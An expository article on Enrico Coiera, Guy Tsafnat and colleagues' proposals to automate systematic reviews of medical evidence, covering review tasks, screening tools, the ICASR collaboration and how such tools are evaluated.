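# Enrico Coiera and the automation of systematic reviews

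## Systematic reviews, their delays and the researchers who proposed automating them

Enrico Coiera is an Australian researcher in health informatics, the study of how information is recorded, shared and used in medicine. In 2013 he and three colleagues, Guy Tsafnat, Adam Dunn and Paul Glasziou, proposed that computers should take over most of the work of systematic reviews. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question, using a method fixed in advance. Doctors and guideline writers depend on these reviews because single trials are often too small to settle a question, and because people who pick trials from memory may choose those that support their view. Many of the best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international organisation that also publishes a handbook on conducting them.

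### One question from protocol to report

*Systematic review automation technologies* (Tsafnat, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) divides a systematic review into as many as 15 tasks. A review Glasziou co-wrote, on whether antibiotics help people with a sore throat, can illustrate most of them. The question matters because antibiotics do nothing against viruses, can cause diarrhoea and rash, and lose their effect as bacteria become resistant.

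Reviewers begin by writing a protocol that sets the question, searches, inclusion rules and analysis. For a treatment, the protocol names the population, intervention, control and outcome (PICO). In *Antibiotics for treatment of sore throat in children and adults* (Spinks, Glasziou and Del Mar, 2021), the population was children and adults who had sought medical care for a sore throat, the intervention was antibiotics, and the outcomes were symptoms and complications. Only trials that had assigned patients to antibiotics or a control group at random, or nearly so, were eligible. Cochrane sends protocols to peer reviewers before the search begins, which makes it harder for authors to adjust the rules after seeing the results.

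The next step is the search, which for the sore throat review covered three databases of medical literature, one of them back to 1966, and two registries in which researchers record their trials. Registries matter because only about half of all clinical trials are published. Each database has its own query language and vocabulary, so the searcher has to rewrite the query for each one. The reviewers then remove duplicates. Matching titles doesn't catch them all, because two articles with different titles and different authors can report the same trial, whose patients would then be counted twice.

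Screening means deciding which of the retrieved articles meet the inclusion rules. Reviewers check titles and abstracts first, then read the full text of the articles that remain. For the sore throat review, two authors did this independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Many reviewers also look through the references in the articles they have kept, and the later articles that cite them, to find trials that the keyword search missed. The 2021 edition of *Antibiotics for treatment of sore throat in children and adults* includes 29 trials with 15,337 cases of sore throat.

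Next, the reviewers extract the data, again usually in pairs, by copying each trial's methods and results into a common format. This can be difficult, and Tsafnat and colleagues give an example from a trial of the blood-pressure drug olmesartan. The article states in one sentence that the olmesartan group had 288 patients, and in another that 116 patients in that group (41.1%) had the primary outcome. But 116 is 40.3% of 288, so the percentage must be based on fewer patients, and a reviewer has to find out who is missing and why before using either figure.

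The reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct have distorted its result. For instance, if doctors could tell which patient would get the antibiotic next, they might have steered sicker patients towards it.

When trials are similar enough, a meta-analysis pools their results statistically. GPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians, quotes the sore throat review's pooled figure for acute rheumatic fever, a rare but serious complication. Across 18 studies with 12,249 participants, the odds of rheumatic fever within two months were about a third as high with antibiotics as without (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.50). Few single trials could have measured such a rare outcome this well.

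The last step is writing the report, which gives the pooled results, a diagram of how many articles were removed at each stage, and the authors' interpretation. The sore throat review came out on 9 December 2021, eight months after its last search.

### Recall and precision

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all relevant studies that a search or tool finds. Precision is the share of the studies found that are relevant. Raising one tends to lower the other. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* explains that a search with many broad terms brings in a lot of irrelevant records, while a search with a few exact terms misses studies whose authors described them vaguely. Cochrane requires its authors to maximise recall and to accept whatever precision they can reasonably get.

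Missing a relevant trial does much more harm than retrieving an irrelevant article, which only wastes a little of a screener's time. A missed trial will probably never enter the analysis unless someone happens to find it by following citations. Trials with disappointing results are harder to find, and a review without them makes the treatment look better than it is.

High recall requires a great deal of reading. Tsafnat and colleagues cite a comparison in which Google Scholar led to twice as many relevant articles as PubMed, the main free index of medical literature, but also twice as many irrelevant ones. Recall and the amount of screening both doubled, while precision stayed the same. Tsafnat's team put the worst-case precision at 0.3%, or three relevant documents per thousand. At that rate, a review that ends with 29 trials would start with nearly 10,000 records. However, the 0.3% comes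 from a 2001 study of internet searches for unpublished trials, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary database search.

### How long reviews take

The case for automating systematic reviews began with a backlog of overdue updates. Authors following Cochrane's handbook at the time were supposed to examine every review every two years and update it if needed. In *The automation of systematic reviews* (2013), Tsafnat, Dunn and colleagues wrote that this happened for only a third of reviews, and that an update could take as long as the original. In their 2014 survey, they reported that a review typically took 12 to 24 months. New trials can appear in that time, so reviewers may have to search again before they publish.

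The newest figures are no better. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, tracked 8,137 protocols and 8,477 reviews in the Cochrane Library. About 72% of the protocols led to a review, after a median of 25.7 months, and Cochrane withdrew another 10%. Of the reviews, 64.3% had never been updated. For those that had, the median time between versions was 57.2 months.

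The 25.7 months run from publication of the protocol to publication of the review, so they include editing and peer review. The older estimate may cover a different stretch of the work, so the difference between the two doesn't show that reviews have become slower since 2014. The 64.3% also includes reviews too recent for an update to be expected. Reviews elsewhere can be quicker. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review of animal studies?* reports a median of about 11 months, although only around half of the protocols in that study led to a published review.

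It is harder to say how much harm the delay does. Li and colleagues point out that a review without an update may simply have had no new evidence to add. In *Updating a review*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) cite a study of 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005. The median review needed an update after 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews were out of date within two years and 7% were already out of date on publication.

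Glasziou himself helped produce some of the evidence against the urgency of updating reviews. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, he, Bastian, Doust and colleagues (2019) followed the Cochrane reviews that were updated in 2003. By the end of 2018, the median review in this group had gone seven years without a new version. But only 2.8% of the 2003 updates had led to a major change of conclusion. Most old reviews are therefore probably still largely right, but identifying the few that are not usually means searching and screening all over again.

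Cochrane has since dropped the two-year rule. In *When and how to update systematic reviews*, Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) describe how it first aimed to update reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority. Since April 2025 Cochrane has asked authors who propose an update a set of questions, such as whether new studies are likely to qualify and whether anyone still uses the treatment. Under these rules a ten-year-old review of a settled question need not be overdue, so no current figure corresponds exactly to the "third of reviews" from 2013.

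### The researchers and their earlier systems

Coiera trained in both medicine and computer science. According to the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), he worked at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol from 1990 to 1998 and then returned to Australia. There he founded the Centre for Health Informatics at the University of New South Wales. The centre moved to Macquarie University in Sydney in 2014, according to the university's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics*.

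Tsafnat and Dunn were research fellows at this centre when the 2013 paper appeared. Tsafnat is a computer scientist who later ran the Computable Evidence Lab at Macquarie and co-founded the International Collaboration for the Automation of Systematic Reviews (ICASR). According to EBRNetwork's *Guy Tsafnat*, he founded Evidentli in 2018. The company sells automation for producing medical evidence, so he has had a commercial interest in the idea since then. Dunn, now at the University of Sydney, has worked on the link between trial registries and reviews. Macquarie University's project page for *Automation of clinical evidence identification and synthesis* lists several of his publications on matching registered trials to published results and on predicting which reviews would change their conclusions if updated.

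Glasziou, a professor at Bond University in Queensland, was the one with direct experience of reviewing. In 2010 he wrote a paper with Hilda Bastian and Iain Chalmers on the volume of new research, which they estimated at seventy-five trials and eleven systematic reviews a day.

Coiera came to the problem through work on search engines. A doctor with a question between two patients had to know which online source to search and how to phrase the query. *Architecture for Knowledge-Based and Federated Search of Online Clinical Evidence* (Coiera, Walther and colleagues, 2005) describes Quick Clinical, a system that handled both tasks. It was a federated search engine, which sent one query to many sources and merged the answers. The doctor chose a purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and typed keywords into labelled fields. One component split the request into a query for each source and sent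 them all at once. A "wrapper" for each source translated the query into that source's language and the results into a common format.

The system also stored search strategies that expert searchers had developed. If a doctor chose "diagnosis" and typed "asthma", Quick Clinical could add terms such as "sensitivity" and "specificity" to the Medline query, because those words tend to indicate studies of diagnostic tests.

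In a four-week trial, 227 family doctors across Australia ran 1,662 searches with the system. A search took 4.9 seconds on average, of which 0.12 seconds was the program's own processing and the rest was spent waiting for the slowest source. These figures don't show whether the doctors made better decisions. To test that, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2006), in *Protocol for the Quick Clinical study*, planned a randomised trial in which 200 general practitioners would have the system for a year or go without it.

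Quick Clinical suited doctors who wanted one good answer within seconds, but it was a poor tool for systematic reviewers, who need to find every relevant trial. Its filters favoured precision, and it went ahead without any source that failed to reply within 15 or 30 seconds. The 2014 survey lists it among the tools for the search stage but notes that its sources were limited and not optimised for reviews. Its method of translating one query for many databases did carry over to systematic reviews, as did the idea that a machine can store an expert's search strategy and repeat it. Coiera and his co-authors also hoped that a later version would combine its search results into "a meaningful coherent story", much as a reviewer does at the end of a review.

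Tsafnat and Coiera (2009) approached the combining of evidence more abstractly in *Computational Reasoning across Multiple Models*, which considers how a program could use several computer models of biology and disease together to support a clinical decision. They called such a combination a multimodel and examined how to select the right models, how to join them, and how a computer could help to construct them. A program could chain a model that predicts how far a drug lowers blood pressure to one that predicts stroke risk from blood pressure, but only if the first model's output means the same as the second model's input. Pooling trials presents a similar difficulty when they measure one outcome on different scales.

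The 2009 paper is a research agenda that was not about systematic reviews. The 2014 survey later connected it to them by citing it on checking a protocol for contradictions and on reasoning about trials with unusual designs. Joining models was still an open problem in 2022, when *CBK model composition using paired web services and executable functions* addressed the 2009 paper's challenge by proposing a way to connect models through their inputs and outputs.

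Coiera was first author of the Quick Clinical paper, but Tsafnat was first author of the 2009 paper and of both papers that proposed automating reviews. According to a note in the 2014 survey, Tsafnat designed and drafted the survey, and searched the literature with Miew Keen Choong and Filippo Galgani. Glasziou advised on the tasks and processes of reviewing, Dunn on clinical evidence and its appraisal, and Coiera on decision support and informatics.

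## The review protocol as a program that a computer can run

Tsafnat and colleagues made their proposal in a short article in the BMJ, a British medical journal, in January 2013. The 2014 survey then went through the existing software task by task. The two papers make the following argument. Researchers publish trials faster than people can review them. Only the question and the protocol of a review need human judgement, and a computer can do the remaining technical work by following the protocol exactly. Programs already exist for many of the technical steps, and engineers can join them into one system. Anyone could then run a review whenever they needed one.

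### A recipe for a machine

The 2013 paper compares the software its authors wanted to the machines in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, which record craftsmen's hand movements and replay them to make perfect copies. The software would likewise learn from reviewers and repeat what they did. The comparison is imperfect because the machines work on the same material every time, whereas an update of a review has to deal with new trials.

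The backlog of overdue updates supports the claim that reviewers can't keep pace, but it doesn't show that automation is the right response. Cochrane responded instead by updating reviews according to need. Tsafnat and colleagues thought that hand-crafted reviewing was no longer sustainable, and wanted to move some of the effort into building software. They wrote that automating even small steps would shorten a review, and that people would delegate more of the process "with time and trust".

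Coiera and his co-authors called the protocol a "recipe" that a computer could carry out. Reviewers would write the protocol in a program that let them edit and test it, then run it at the push of a button. Open repositories would store validated protocols and run them on request. A doctor who wanted to know whether antibiotics help a sore throat could run the protocol and get an answer from every trial available that day, instead of depending on a search from 2021.

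The 2014 survey extended the comparison with software. If someone found a mistake in a protocol, its authors could correct and redistribute it, and every later run would include the correction. A program could also check the protocol before anyone ran it, and warn that a review of women with prostate cancer was probably a mistake, or that the inclusion rules ignored age when the disease was more common in some age groups.

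The authors thought that such checks might make peer review of protocols unnecessary. Elsewhere they suggested that the finished report would not need peer review either, because the computer would produce it from a protocol that had already passed review. Adopting both suggestions would leave no outside reviewer at any stage. A consistency check can catch contradictions in a protocol, but not the choice of an outcome that doesn't matter to patients.

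### From four tasks to fifteen

The 2013 paper divides a review into four tasks. The survey's 15 are a finer version of these, together with the preparation, which the earlier paper had treated as separate from conducting a review. The two lists match only roughly:

| Tasks in 2013 | Tasks in 2014 |
|---|---|
| (Preparation, outside the four tasks) | Formulate the question; find previous systematic reviews; write the protocol; devise the search strategy |
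| Retrieve the evidence | Search; remove duplicates; screen abstracts; obtain the full articles; screen the full articles; follow citations; search again before publication |
| Evaluate risk of bias | No separate task; part of screening |
| Synthesise the evidence | Extract data; convert results to a common format; meta-analyse |
| Publish the review | Write up |

Some difficulties became clear only in the longer list. In 2013 the authors described evidence retrieval as "well understood and easily done", but by 2014 they reported that nobody had yet demonstrated automatic translation of a query between databases that index articles with different subject vocabularies. Obtaining the full articles was also difficult because it could involve subscriptions, paper archives and emails to their authors.

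Some of the 15 tasks exist only because people are slow. A system that finished within a day could skip the second search before publication. Reviewers screen abstracts first because obtaining and reading whole articles takes a long time. Software that could fetch every article might screen the full text directly, which is a better basis for deciding what to include.

Automation could also make a task larger. A program that follows citations can pursue far more of them than a person would. Tsafnat and colleagues cite a study in which this would have benefited more than 95% of searches. But the program needs a rule for when to stop, or it will retrieve more articles than anyone can appraise.

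### Judgement about risk of bias

Assessing risk of bias is the hardest case for the division between creative and technical work. It comes after the protocol, on the technical side, but often requires judgement because the same flaw can be serious for one outcome and minor for another. In a trial of antibiotics for sore throat, for example, patients who know they received the antibiotic may report less pain because they expect to feel better. Their knowledge is much less likely to affect whether a doctor diagnoses rheumatic fever.

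Tsafnat and colleagues acknowledged that assessing risk of bias sometimes requires judgement, which depends on the outcome, the treatment and the question. They proposed moving this work to the protocol stage, when a reviewer would train the system to make the judgements that the particular review required. A classification program would then assess each trial accordingly, and reviewers would monitor the quality of its work.

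This could work for judgements that a reviewer can foresee, such as how to treat unblinded trials when the outcome is pain. It is less clear where the training examples would come from. Tsafnat, Glasziou and colleagues (2018), in *Automated screening of research studies for systematic reviews using study characteristics*, noted that screening programs need many human decisions before they become reliable. Screening produces thousands of decisions, but the sore throat review has only 29 trials on which to judge risk of bias. If the reviewers trained the system on those 29, they would have to read them before finishing the protocol, which would defeat the protocol's purpose.

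Training on trials from other reviews would avoid both problems. Writing about living systematic reviews, which reviewers update whenever new evidence appears, Thomas and colleagues point out that human decisions can train software for use across many reviews. But a system trained this way learns how reviewers usually judge trials. The 2014 survey proposed training within each protocol because the right judgement varies from one review to the next.

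Monitoring the program is also difficult, because a reviewer has to read a trial to find out whether the program judged it correctly, and reading trials is most of the work that automation was supposed to save. Checking a sample takes less work, but one large trial can dominate a pooled result, and the sample may not include it. The survey doesn't specify how much to check, or who would do the checking when a doctor runs a stored protocol years later with no reviewer present.

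People also need to use judgement at the end of the review. The survey describes a system in which they do all the manual work while defining the review, but they still have to interpret the collected studies afterwards. According to the survey, writing the conclusion may also need more human involvement than laying out the text.

Experienced reviewers divide the work somewhat differently from the 2014 survey. In *Delphi survey on the most promising areas and methods*, Mahmić-Kaknjo, Tomić and colleagues (2023) asked them about 19 steps, a list that drew partly on the earlier survey's 15. Of the 33 who completed the first round, 30 wanted data extraction to be a priority for better methods and automation, and 27 said the same of screening abstracts. But more than two-thirds also wanted progress on critical appraisal, which includes judging risk of bias, and on writing the protocol, which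 the 2014 survey had assigned to human creativity.

They did resist automating GRADE, a system for rating how much confidence the combined evidence deserves. In the second round, 19 of 24 agreed that it needs human judgement and has little potential for automation. This poses a difficulty for the 2014 proposal, because a GRADE rating depends partly on risk of bias. However, the group was small, and the organisers recruited it through personal contacts. The survey is also better evidence of where reviewers think judgement matters than of what software can do, and it closed in May 2022, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

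### The tools available in 2014

The 2014 survey lists ten tools as examples and gives the limitations of each. For data extraction alone, *Automating data extraction in systematic reviews* found 26 studies where the survey had highlighted three.

ExaCT, one of the ten, highlights the sentences in a trial report that describe details such as the patients, treatment and randomisation. Its precision and recall were above 90%, according to the 2013 paper. But finding the right sentence is the easier part of extraction. ExaCT could not connect an outcome with the group of patients it belonged to, so it would not have resolved the mismatched percentage in the olmesartan trial.

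Other extraction programs had similar gaps. They handled one sentence at a time and assumed that each patient in a trial joins one group or drops out. This excluded crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. WebPlotDigitizer could read numbers off a graph, but it didn't support survival curves, which are common in clinical trials and plot how many patients remain alive or free of an event over time.

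The tools were also hard to connect. ExaCT delivered its results only as web pages. Meta-analyst, which pooled results, had limited connections to extraction programs. RevMan-HAL could draft the results and conclusions of a review, but only from files made with RevMan, Cochrane's own review software. Tsafnat and colleagues were hopeful because many complex systems have grown out of simpler ones. That is a fair reason to expect that engineers could solve the file format problem, but connecting the tools also lets errors from one carry into the next.

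Screening has the clearest figures. A program called Abstrackr builds a model from the words in the titles and abstracts of articles that a reviewer has included or excluded. Once it has enough examples of both, it can screen the rest. Tsafnat and colleagues reported that systems of this kind cut the number of documents needing manual screening by 30% to 50%, usually with a loss of up to 5% in recall.

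Suppose a search returns 6,000 citations, of which 60 are relevant. A tool that halves the screening spares the reviewer 3,000 abstracts, which would take 50 hours to read at a minute each. With a 5% loss of recall, it may also miss 3 of the 60 relevant studies. If a second program later in the review lost 5% of the remaining 57, the total missed would be about 6.

How much this matters depends on which studies are missing. Losing three small trials out of 60 might hardly change a pooled result. But one large trial could contain most of the cases of a rare complication such as rheumatic fever. People who screen by hand also miss studies, so a tool with imperfect recall isn't necessarily worse than the reviewers it replaces.

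### Extracting data before screening

By 2022 Coiera no longer thought software should copy reviewers step by step. In *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Coiera and Liu (2022) argued that a machine may do better with different steps or a different order, because its capabilities differ from a person's. Reviewers screen articles before extracting data because extraction takes them a long time. A computer can quickly extract information from every abstract and then use it to decide which articles to keep.

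The idea had come from the 2018 paper, in which Tsafnat and colleagues, including Coiera, tested it on three reviews of environmental hazards: air pollution and lung cancer, the industrial chemical PFOA and fetal growth, and the plastics chemical bisphenol A and obesity. A program searched 4,965 abstracts for phrases describing the population, exposure, outcome and any confounders (other factors that might explain a link between the exposure and the outcome). The researchers then compared six rules for deciding which abstracts to keep.

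A rule that required all four elements missed most of the relevant studies, partly because abstracts often omit confounders. The best rule kept any abstract that mentioned both the exposure and the outcome. It excluded 93.7% of the articles, which would have left 315 abstracts for a person to read, and kept 44 of the 45 relevant ones, a recall of 98%. The study it missed used the broader term "PFC", while the program's dictionary contained "PFOA".

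These figures probably flatter the method. The researchers built the program's rules by studying the 17 relevant articles in the PFOA review and adjusted its dictionaries for the other two topics, then measured recall on the same three reviews. They thought this did not bias the result, because the program only stood in for a fully automatic extraction tool that someone might build later. But a new tool would not have had that preparation. Also, five relevant studies from the obesity review had dropped out before the test because they had no retrievable abstract. The experiment is a good reason to try the new order, but it doesn't show that a tool could reach 98% on an unfamiliar topic.

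Coiera and Liu's predictions about timing were more cautious than those in the earlier papers. They wrote that completely automating the process was "beyond today's state of the art" and that its adoption was likely to be "gradual and incremental". In 2022, most tools worked separately, and a person chose and operated each one. They expected the next stage to be pipelines, in which each tool produces output in a standard format that the next tool can read. Researchers could share a pipeline, compare it with others on the same data and improve it. The last stage would be reviews that appear almost instantly in response to a question.

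Coiera and Liu also argued that people alone could not keep reviews current. During the COVID-19 pandemic, teams maintained living reviews of many treatments, and Cochrane tried reappraising the literature every one to three months. Coiera and Liu welcomed this work but thought it took too much expert labour to become the standard for all reviews.

### Trials published as computable evidence

Coiera and Liu saw automating systematic reviews as part of a larger aim. Researchers now turn their data into prose, and reviewers then try to recover the data from it. If researchers instead published their trials as computable evidence, meaning structured data that software can combine directly, much of this extraction would be unnecessary. For instance, the number of patients behind each percentage in the olmesartan trial could have had its own field in the record.

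The idea is older than the proposal to automate reviews. In *Beyond Trial Registration*, Sim and Detmer (2005) called for a global "trial bank" that computers could process. One of their concerns was that companies had withheld unfavourable results. In 2004, for example, GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. The 2013 BMJ paper also mentioned structured trial banks as a good basis for automation, although most of its examples were about published articles.

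Dunn and Bourgeois (2020), in *Is it time for computable evidence synthesis?*, later argued for shifting the focus from journal articles to trial registries. Journal articles are a delayed, incomplete and sometimes biased source of results. Registries already hold some results as structured data, which may be available sooner and be more complete. Software could monitor a registry, assign each new trial to an existing review and signal when that review needs an update.

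Coiera and Liu wrote that computable evidence would require agreed standards for publishing trials, rules that let outsiders analyse the data, and software that can combine them. Agreeing on standards is difficult because researchers describe the same thing in different ways. Sanchez-Graillet, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Open challenges for the automatic synthesis of clinical trials*, studied 211 abstracts on glaucoma and type 2 diabetes whose contents were already structured. Even so, pressure inside the eye during the day appeared under several names, including "daytime IOP" and "diurnal intraocular pressure". Some diabetes trials put a target value into the name of the outcome, and others measured the same outcome at different times or in different units.

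One remedy is a core outcome set, a minimum list of outcomes that doctors, patients and others agree every trial of a disease should measure. When Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues sorted the diabetes outcomes using such a set, 82% fitted its categories. They recommended that journals and registries require standard outcomes, or an explanation from authors who don't use them. Many journals and registries don't require this, and most diseases still lack a suitable set.

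A recent cancer project ran into the same difficulty. Boesen, Hirt and colleagues describe a continuously updated database of immunotherapy trials in *Rationale and Design of the Cancer Immunotherapy Evidence Living (CIEL) Library*. The database's main limitations include the time needed to extract information from articles and the poor reporting of the trials. The authors hope that complete registry reporting will one day allow full automation, but they call this a theoretical ideal.

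Structured data would not settle the question of bias either. A registry entry can record that a trial assigned patients at random, but a reviewer may still have to judge whether the staff did so properly.

Even perfect data from every trial would leave some clinical questions unanswered. Coiera and Liu note that trials are expensive and usually exclude patients who have other diseases. A doctor treating someone with both diabetes and kidney failure may therefore find no trial that included such a patient. Trials also may not collect the data needed to predict how an illness will develop. For these questions, Coiera and Liu look to electronic health records, which they hope eventually to combine with trial results. But doctors choose treatments for the patients in those records, so people who received a drug may already have been sicker than people who did not. Coiera and Liu also warn that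 it is hard to find enough similar patients, especially when the disease is rare or the patient has several conditions.

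## The international collaboration and its criteria for trusting a tool

The programs in the 2014 survey came from separate teams and rarely worked together. In October 2015, 24 people met in Vienna to change this and founded the International Collaboration for the Automation of Systematic Reviews (ICASR). *Making progress with the automation of systematic reviews* (Beller, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes the meeting, which lasted one day, had no sponsor and took place alongside Cochrane's annual conference, the Colloquium. The participants included librarians, software engineers, statisticians and a linguist. There were probably few sceptics, because the organisers invited people they knew from work on automation tools, who could then invite others.

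Coiera was not one of the founders. The 2018 paper lists 24 members of the group, including Tsafnat and Glasziou but not Coiera or Dunn. Coiera also isn't among the authors on ICASR's *Papers* page, or on the organising committees for 2018 and 2024. Glasziou was on both committees, and Tsafnat was on the 2018 one only. ICASR does list the Centre for Health Informatics, which Coiera founded, as a collaborator, and its entry describes Piano, a system for automating reviews and observational studies that the centre developed with Tsafnat's company Evidentli. Coiera's clearest link to ICASR is the two founding papers, from which Beller and colleagues took their division of a review into four tasks and then 15.

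### The Vienna Principles

By the end of the day in Vienna, the participants had agreed on eight principles for building and testing tools. Several address problems that had already come up in the 2014 survey.

Tools such as ExaCT could not easily pass their results to other programs. Under the principle on flexibility, developers should provide a clear output after each step, in common file formats, and let other programs call their tool directly. A reviewer can then replace one tool without replacing the others, including when its developer stops supporting it.

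Beller and colleagues wrote that developers worked in isolation and that much of their software was neglected or abandoned. They attributed this to funding limits. Research groups could sometimes get money to automate a small task that interested them, but not-for-profit groups couldn't afford to develop commercial products or keep paying licence fees for them. One of ICASR's principles therefore asks developers to share their code, evaluation data and test collections, preferably for free, so that others can build on them. Sharing code doesn't fund its maintenance, so the founders also wanted ICASR to help teams find public or charitable funding.

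The principle on evaluation addresses developers who evaluate their own tools, as Tsafnat and colleagues did in their 2018 screening experiment. Under this principle, developers should use replicable methods and publish their data so that a third party can repeat the test. Beller and colleagues also wanted evaluators to assess the user interface and how well a tool fits into the rest of the review.

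The other five principles are about where developers should put their effort. Of the eight tools shown in Vienna, three were mainly for screening citations, and none was mainly for extracting data or judging risk of bias. The founders wanted developers to improve every task and to support other kinds of evidence synthesis, such as scoping reviews, which map the research on a topic. They also called for collaboration between specialists, continuous improvement and adherence to existing review standards. These aims can conflict. Beller and colleagues wanted developers to release tools as they became ready and improve them through users' feedback, but a reviewer who relies on an early version may publish its mistakes.

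The founders listed several problems the principles left unsolved, including the tension between commercial and non-commercial development. They also had no method for keeping an audit trail, a record of which tools a team had used and what each had changed. Suppose one program extracts the figure 41.1% from the olmesartan trial, a reviewer corrects it, and a second program pools the corrected figure. Without a record of these steps, nobody could later check the correction or repeat it when updating the review. The 2013 proposal, in which anyone could rerun a stored protocol, depends on such a record.

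### Four levels of automation

ICASR's attention soon turned from connecting tools to testing them. According to *Still moving toward automation of the systematic review process*, its 2017 meeting in London concluded that the most pressing needs were ways to validate the existing tools and better access to test collections. By then reviewers had many tools to choose from but seldom let them make decisions. O’Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues (2019), in *A question of trust*, tried to explain why. Thomas and Glasziou were among the co-authors, and Annette O'Connor, the first author, worked on reviews in animal health at Iowa State University. The paper sorts tools into four levels:

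| Level | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manages files | Reference management software |
| 2 | Puts the work in a better order | Ranking abstracts by likely relevance |
| 3 | Does a task, but unreliably, so a person supervises or can overrule it | Detecting duplicate articles |
| 4 | Does a task with no human part | Deciding which articles to include |

When reviewers did use machine learning for screening, they usually stopped at level 2. If a search returns 6,000 citations and 60 are relevant, a good ranking puts most of the 60 near the top. The team can start obtaining and reading those articles within days, so the review finishes sooner. But someone still has to check all 6,000 abstracts, so the amount of work barely changes. The large savings that Tsafnat and colleagues promised in 2013 require levels 3 and 4.

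### Testing a tool like a diagnostic test

O'Connor and colleagues argued that reviewers would not hand over decisions to a tool without credible evidence that it was at least non-inferior to current practice. Non-inferiority means that the new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose reviewers would accept a tool whose recall is up to 5 percentage points below their own. In a test, its recall is 1 point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The tool passes because even the worst plausible shortfall is within the margin. In a smaller test, the interval might run from 8 points lower to 6 points higher. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the tool would fail because a shortfall of more than 5 points would still be plausible.

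The paper recommends measuring a tool's accuracy with the methods used for diagnostic tests. Researchers apply a new diagnostic test to a group of patients and compare the results with those of the best available test, the gold standard. For a screening program, citations take the place of patients, and the reviewers' decisions are usually the gold standard. The same method works for assessing risk of bias, where the program and the reviewer each rate a trial's risk as high, low or unclear. O'Connor and colleagues expected clinicians and health officials to trust results in this form because they already knew how to read them.

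Data extraction fits this model less well. The paper treats it as classification too: the program decides whether a group of words describes a given characteristic of the trial. A program could get full credit for marking "41.1%" as the olmesartan trial's primary result even if it didn't resolve the mismatch in patient numbers.

The authors didn't think accuracy would be enough. A team that fears a grant panel or a journal will reject an automated review has good reason to avoid even a tool that makes better decisions than people do. They therefore wanted respected review groups or funders to use the tools first. Tools also have to suit the way a team works, which varies widely. The Cochrane Schizophrenia Group, for example, copied trial data onto sheets of paper before typing them into its review software. Some teams mark the source of each figure in the article, and a program designed for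 them would create extra work for a team that doesn't. Extracting data before screening, or even before anyone has asked a question, would disrupt the usual division of work further.

This explanation is a hypothesis drawn from a general theory of how innovations spread and from a study of one review group. A later survey partly supports it. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, report that 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had used an automation tool, but that users frequently abandoned these tools. The biggest barrier was uncertainty about how well a given tool performed, not poor accuracy. Publishing better tests could remove that barrier without changing the tools.

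Existing tests of automated screening gave reviewers too little reason to trust the tools. O'Connor and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, none of which met all the criteria for reproducible reporting. A study could fail by leaving out a single detail, so the 33 results were not necessarily wrong. But systematic reviewers spend much of their time criticising research methods, and they are unlikely to trust a tool on evidence they would mark down in a clinical trial.

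### When the human gold standard is wrong

Reviewers are often wrong, but comparing a program with them assumes that they are right. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimate that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, although most are minor.

Suppose a search contains 100 relevant studies and two reviewers find 97 of them. A program finds 98, including 95 that the reviewers found and the 3 they missed. Its true recall is 98%, compared with their 97%. But an evaluator who uses the reviewers' list as the gold standard will calculate the program's recall as 95 out of 97, or 97.9%, and count the 3 extra studies as false alarms. The reviewers score 100% by definition, so no program can beat them. A program that learned from their decisions and missed the same 3 studies would get a perfect score.

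O'Connor and colleagues suggest latent class methods, which treat both the person and the program as fallible and estimate the accuracy of each from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. The simplest versions assume that the two make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful for a program trained on human decisions, because it may have learned human mistakes too.

The paper also proposes that shared test collections should record each reviewer's separate decision and any notes, the arbiter's notes and the final decision. An evaluator could then see which articles the reviewers had disagreed about and re-examine them. Ideally, users could also correct errors in the collection. None of this would catch a study that both reviewers and the program had missed.

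### From London to Kraków

ICASR's 2023 meeting, in London, was the first after the release of ChatGPT. O'Connor, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models, updates, and evaluation of automation tools for systematic reviews*, report a cautious discussion. Iain Marshall of King's College London warned that fluent text can hide factual errors, and that constant updates to the models made results nearly impossible to reproduce. The company Elicit presented a method of splitting a hard question into simpler ones and said, without offering evidence, that this solved the problem of invented facts. These judgements concern the models of 2023, which were much weaker than today's, but changes to a model make a review hard to repeat however capable the model is.

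The participants also discussed how to score a screening tool. One common measure, work saved over sampling, is the share of articles the tool excludes minus the share of relevant studies it misses. This score depends on how many of the articles are relevant. A tool that excludes every irrelevant article and misses 5% of the relevant ones scores 85.5% on a set of 2,000 articles with 200 relevant studies, but about 94% on a set of the same size with 20, although it works equally well on both. The participants preferred the true-negative rate, the share of irrelevant articles that the tool correctly excludes, which is 100% for both sets.

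Another proposal was to judge a tool by how much the studies it misses change the review's result, rather than by how many it misses. A further presentation covered statistical rules for when to stop screening a ranked list. A reliable rule would let a team leave the rest of the list unread, so ranking would save work as well as time. O'Connor, Clark and colleagues concluded that no other body could provide guidance on evaluation and that ICASR would have to write it.

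The tenth meeting, in Potsdam in July 2025, was about trustworthy tools. Its programme included a survey of how accurate people expect AI-assisted reviews to be. In its closing slides, ICASR (2025) listed "consensus on accuracy standards" among the areas of progress. But Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria later wrote, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, that reviewers still had not agreed on what counts as good enough.

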